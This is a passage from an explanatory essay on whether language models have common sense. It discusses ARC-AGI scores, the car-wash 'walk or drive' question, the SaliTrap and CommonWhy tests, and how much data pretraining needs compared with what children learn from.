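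By 2024 the best contest entries were learned models. One team, the ARChitects, trained a language model on ARC puzzles and many altered copies, then trained it further on the examples in each test puzzle before it answered. The model scored 53.5%. People still contributed a prior by deciding which alterations, such as rotating the grid or swapping colours, leave a puzzle's rule essentially the same. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. Its training had included about 300 of the 400 puzzles in ARC's public training set.

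In 2025, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu built CompressARC, a network with no pretraining that learned only from the puzzle in front of it, by searching for the shortest description of the examples. It solved 20% of a public set of puzzles. Liao and Gu had built in a preference for simplicity and made the network treat rotated or recoloured versions of a puzzle alike. With these few general priors, it did roughly as well as Wind's 142 operations, though on different puzzles.

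Chollet and his colleagues responded to the rising scores with two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 has more complicated grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, where the player must work out what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on both finishing and using few actions.

| Model and date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
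| o3, May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6, September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025). Most of the others come from *Results*, the score table of the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests. The ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 are for the Astra versions. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the foundation's 70.3%. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

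In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. This helps the model remember a game but gives it no information about the rules. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers such general settings fair if every customer can use them, but rules out software that contains knowledge of the test.

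ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra in the adapted setup used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. It also invented a shorthand for its notes, and in one game wrote "retract10 to2" to record a planned change to a mechanism of colour 10.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that a leading model builds symbolic descriptions of a world. He considered the key question to be how robust this ability is. The model's notes support his view that explicit symbols are useful. But OpenAI's model wrote its own notation for each game, so the notes are also evidence that a learned system can come to use symbols without a hand-built symbolic component. The notes do not establish what happens inside the network.

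These results are strong evidence against the prediction that a learned model needs a store of everyday assertions to deal with something new. They do not cover every kind of novelty, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC excludes most everyday knowledge by design.

### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026). The car has to be at the car wash, but people don't mention this because everyone knows it. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

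In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models, all with public internal probabilities, preferred "walk" to "drive". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close.

Mentioning the car wash made each model somewhat less inclined to walk, by about the same amount at any distance, so the two curves had nearly the same shape. A model that applied the rule "the car must be there" would prefer driving at every distance. Six of the seven models instead recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh always recommended driving, but it had little inclination to walk even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

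A right answer to the car-wash question can therefore come from a general preference for driving. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the hidden requirement. Asked about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for instance, a model should recommend walking. They then calculated

selectivity = share choosing the demanding option when it is needed − share choosing it when it is not

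A model that always recommends driving gets every question of the first kind right and has a selectivity of 0. These are some of the results, for models as they stood in July 2026:

| | Chosen when needed | Chosen when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
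| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the same people had largely agreed. Most models detected most hidden requirements, and they more often inferred a requirement that didn't exist than missed a real one. The exception was the car-wash type of question, in which something has to be present at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time.

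### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

A model can have the relevant fact and still answer the car wash question wrongly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave the question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short template that makes it set out the situation and the task before recommending anything. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the same template was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

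*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, SaliTrap, made up of 1,145 impossible requests, such as ones that involve carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation, and a good answer points out the problem instead of calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, with 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. The more irrelevant numbers a request contained, the worse the models did.

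Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already made a strong model fail, so these scores do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The scores also depend heavily on the type of question. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the best selectivity in Li's test, avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap.

When Wu and colleagues asked four of the models about the same facts without the misleading task, more than 90% of the answers were right. They conclude that the models have the common sense but fail to use it. However, they retested only cases in which a model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, so it is unsurprising that the model knew the fact. The experiment did not cover a further 29% to 60% of requests, depending on the model, for which the answer showed no sign that the model had noticed the problem.

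Telling a model to check first whether a task is possible raised its SaliTrap score substantially. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model could improve just by becoming more likely to call any task impossible. Li and colleagues tested three similar instructions on four models with their paired questions, and only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable improvement, which was small. The perfect score with the short template has the same weakness, because nobody tested the template on a matching question whose right answer was "walk".

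These studies predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. Stronger models did better on SaliTrap, so the newest ones may make fewer such mistakes. But Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but unwise, and reports that it solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what a user wants. This is one reviewer's impression, but it fits the difference between ARC, where finding the goal is part of a closed game, and questions whose answers depend on an unstated purpose.

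### Asking why

*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) tests whether models can explain facts about particular people, places and events, whereas many older tests of common sense are multiple choice. One of its 15,000 questions is why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. Acceptable answers include that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979, and that Choi did not become president through a public election.

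The questions combine general rules with facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Toroghi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 some rules from earlier tests and asked it for more. One example was that citizens do not need a visa to visit a museum in their own country. Two people checked each rule, and only those that both accepted were used. Software then filled in real names and facts from Wikidata.

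Toroghi and colleagues report that strong models, including o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, often gave wrong causes or invented facts, and conclude that commonsense reasoning remains unsolved. Both models are a generation or more behind those of late 2026, and some of the failures may have little to do with common sense. For example, a model whose training data never mentioned An Chang-ok cannot give her year of birth, even if it can apply the rule that people cannot vote before they are born. To make the test, a language model proposed the commonsense knowledge and a knowledge graph supplied the particular facts, which suggests a division of labour opposite to Lenat's.

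### Two readings of pretraining

Researchers interpret this mixture of successes and failures differently. Some think that pretraining on an enormous variety of text gives a model a good prior, so that it favours sensible generalizations even in situations unlike any in that text. Others think pretraining mostly widens the range of familiar cases. On this view, the model still generalizes only a short way from its examples, but it has so many that nearly every ordinary question is close to one.

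A study of much smaller networks shows that the first effect is real. In *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained networks on piano music or computer code, froze everything except the part that represents individual words, and then trained that part on Spanish. These networks predicted Spanish better than networks whose frozen part was random. No piece of music resembles a Spanish sentence closely enough to count as a familiar case, so the networks must have learned something general about how sequences are structured, which is a prior about form, like the assumption about "twice".

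A language model's accuracy can also depend on how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode messages in which every letter had been shifted by the same number of places in the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was likely English text and 13% when it was unlikely. The procedure is the same in both cases, so a model that had fully learned it would do equally well on both. The researchers later found that OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in reasoning, did much better but was still more accurate on likely messages.

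Belova and colleagues give the strongest version of the second reading. They argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, whose texts already contain rigorous abstractions, so they want people to build knowledge graphs for other fields. ARC-AGI-3 is hard to fit into this account because its hidden games are new and come with no text about their rules. However, models could have practised on similar games. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it, which suggests that the model was trained on a good deal of ARC material.

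Among smaller models, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's table. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the first test and 72.44% on the second, though possibly with a different setup. Models that are about equally good at one kind of puzzle can therefore differ greatly in how well their ability carries over to the next.

The car-wash question fits both readings. Training text contains a great deal about whether to walk short distances and very little about going to a car wash without the car, so a model may follow the more familiar pattern. Or it may have learned the right assumptions about washing things but give them too little weight when the question includes a striking number. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to vary how much training text covers a subject while keeping the hidden requirement the same.

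### How much data

If pretraining does supply a prior, it does so at a high price in data. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the estimate behind BabyLM, a contest for training models on a child's ration of language. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, the ratio is

11 trillion words / 100 million words = 110,000

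Children take in more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 20 million bytes a second to the brain over 16,000 waking hours, or 10¹⁵ bytes in all. That is about 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model in 2024. But much of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind also acquire common sense.

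Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) tested how much a network could learn from one child's experience by training it on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera the child wore between the ages of six months and two years. The network started without built-in knowledge of objects or people. After training, it matched words such as "ball" to the correct picture out of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is an achievement with so little data, though it falls far short of what a two-year-old knows.

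The size of the gap depends on what a model is learning. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Yian Zhang et al., 2021) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on one million to one billion words with the original, which was trained on about 30 billion. The models needed 10 to 100 million words to learn most of the grammar and word meaning tested, but far more to learn commonsense knowledge. The winning model in the 2024 BabyLM contest, trained on 100 million words, also did well on grammar but scored just under 60% on a test of basic facts about objects, space and people, where guessing gives 50%.

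A written source could therefore save the most data on everyday knowledge. Researchers could test this by training one model on the 100 million words with a small part replaced by statements from a commonsense knowledge base, and a second model on the same number of words of ordinary text.
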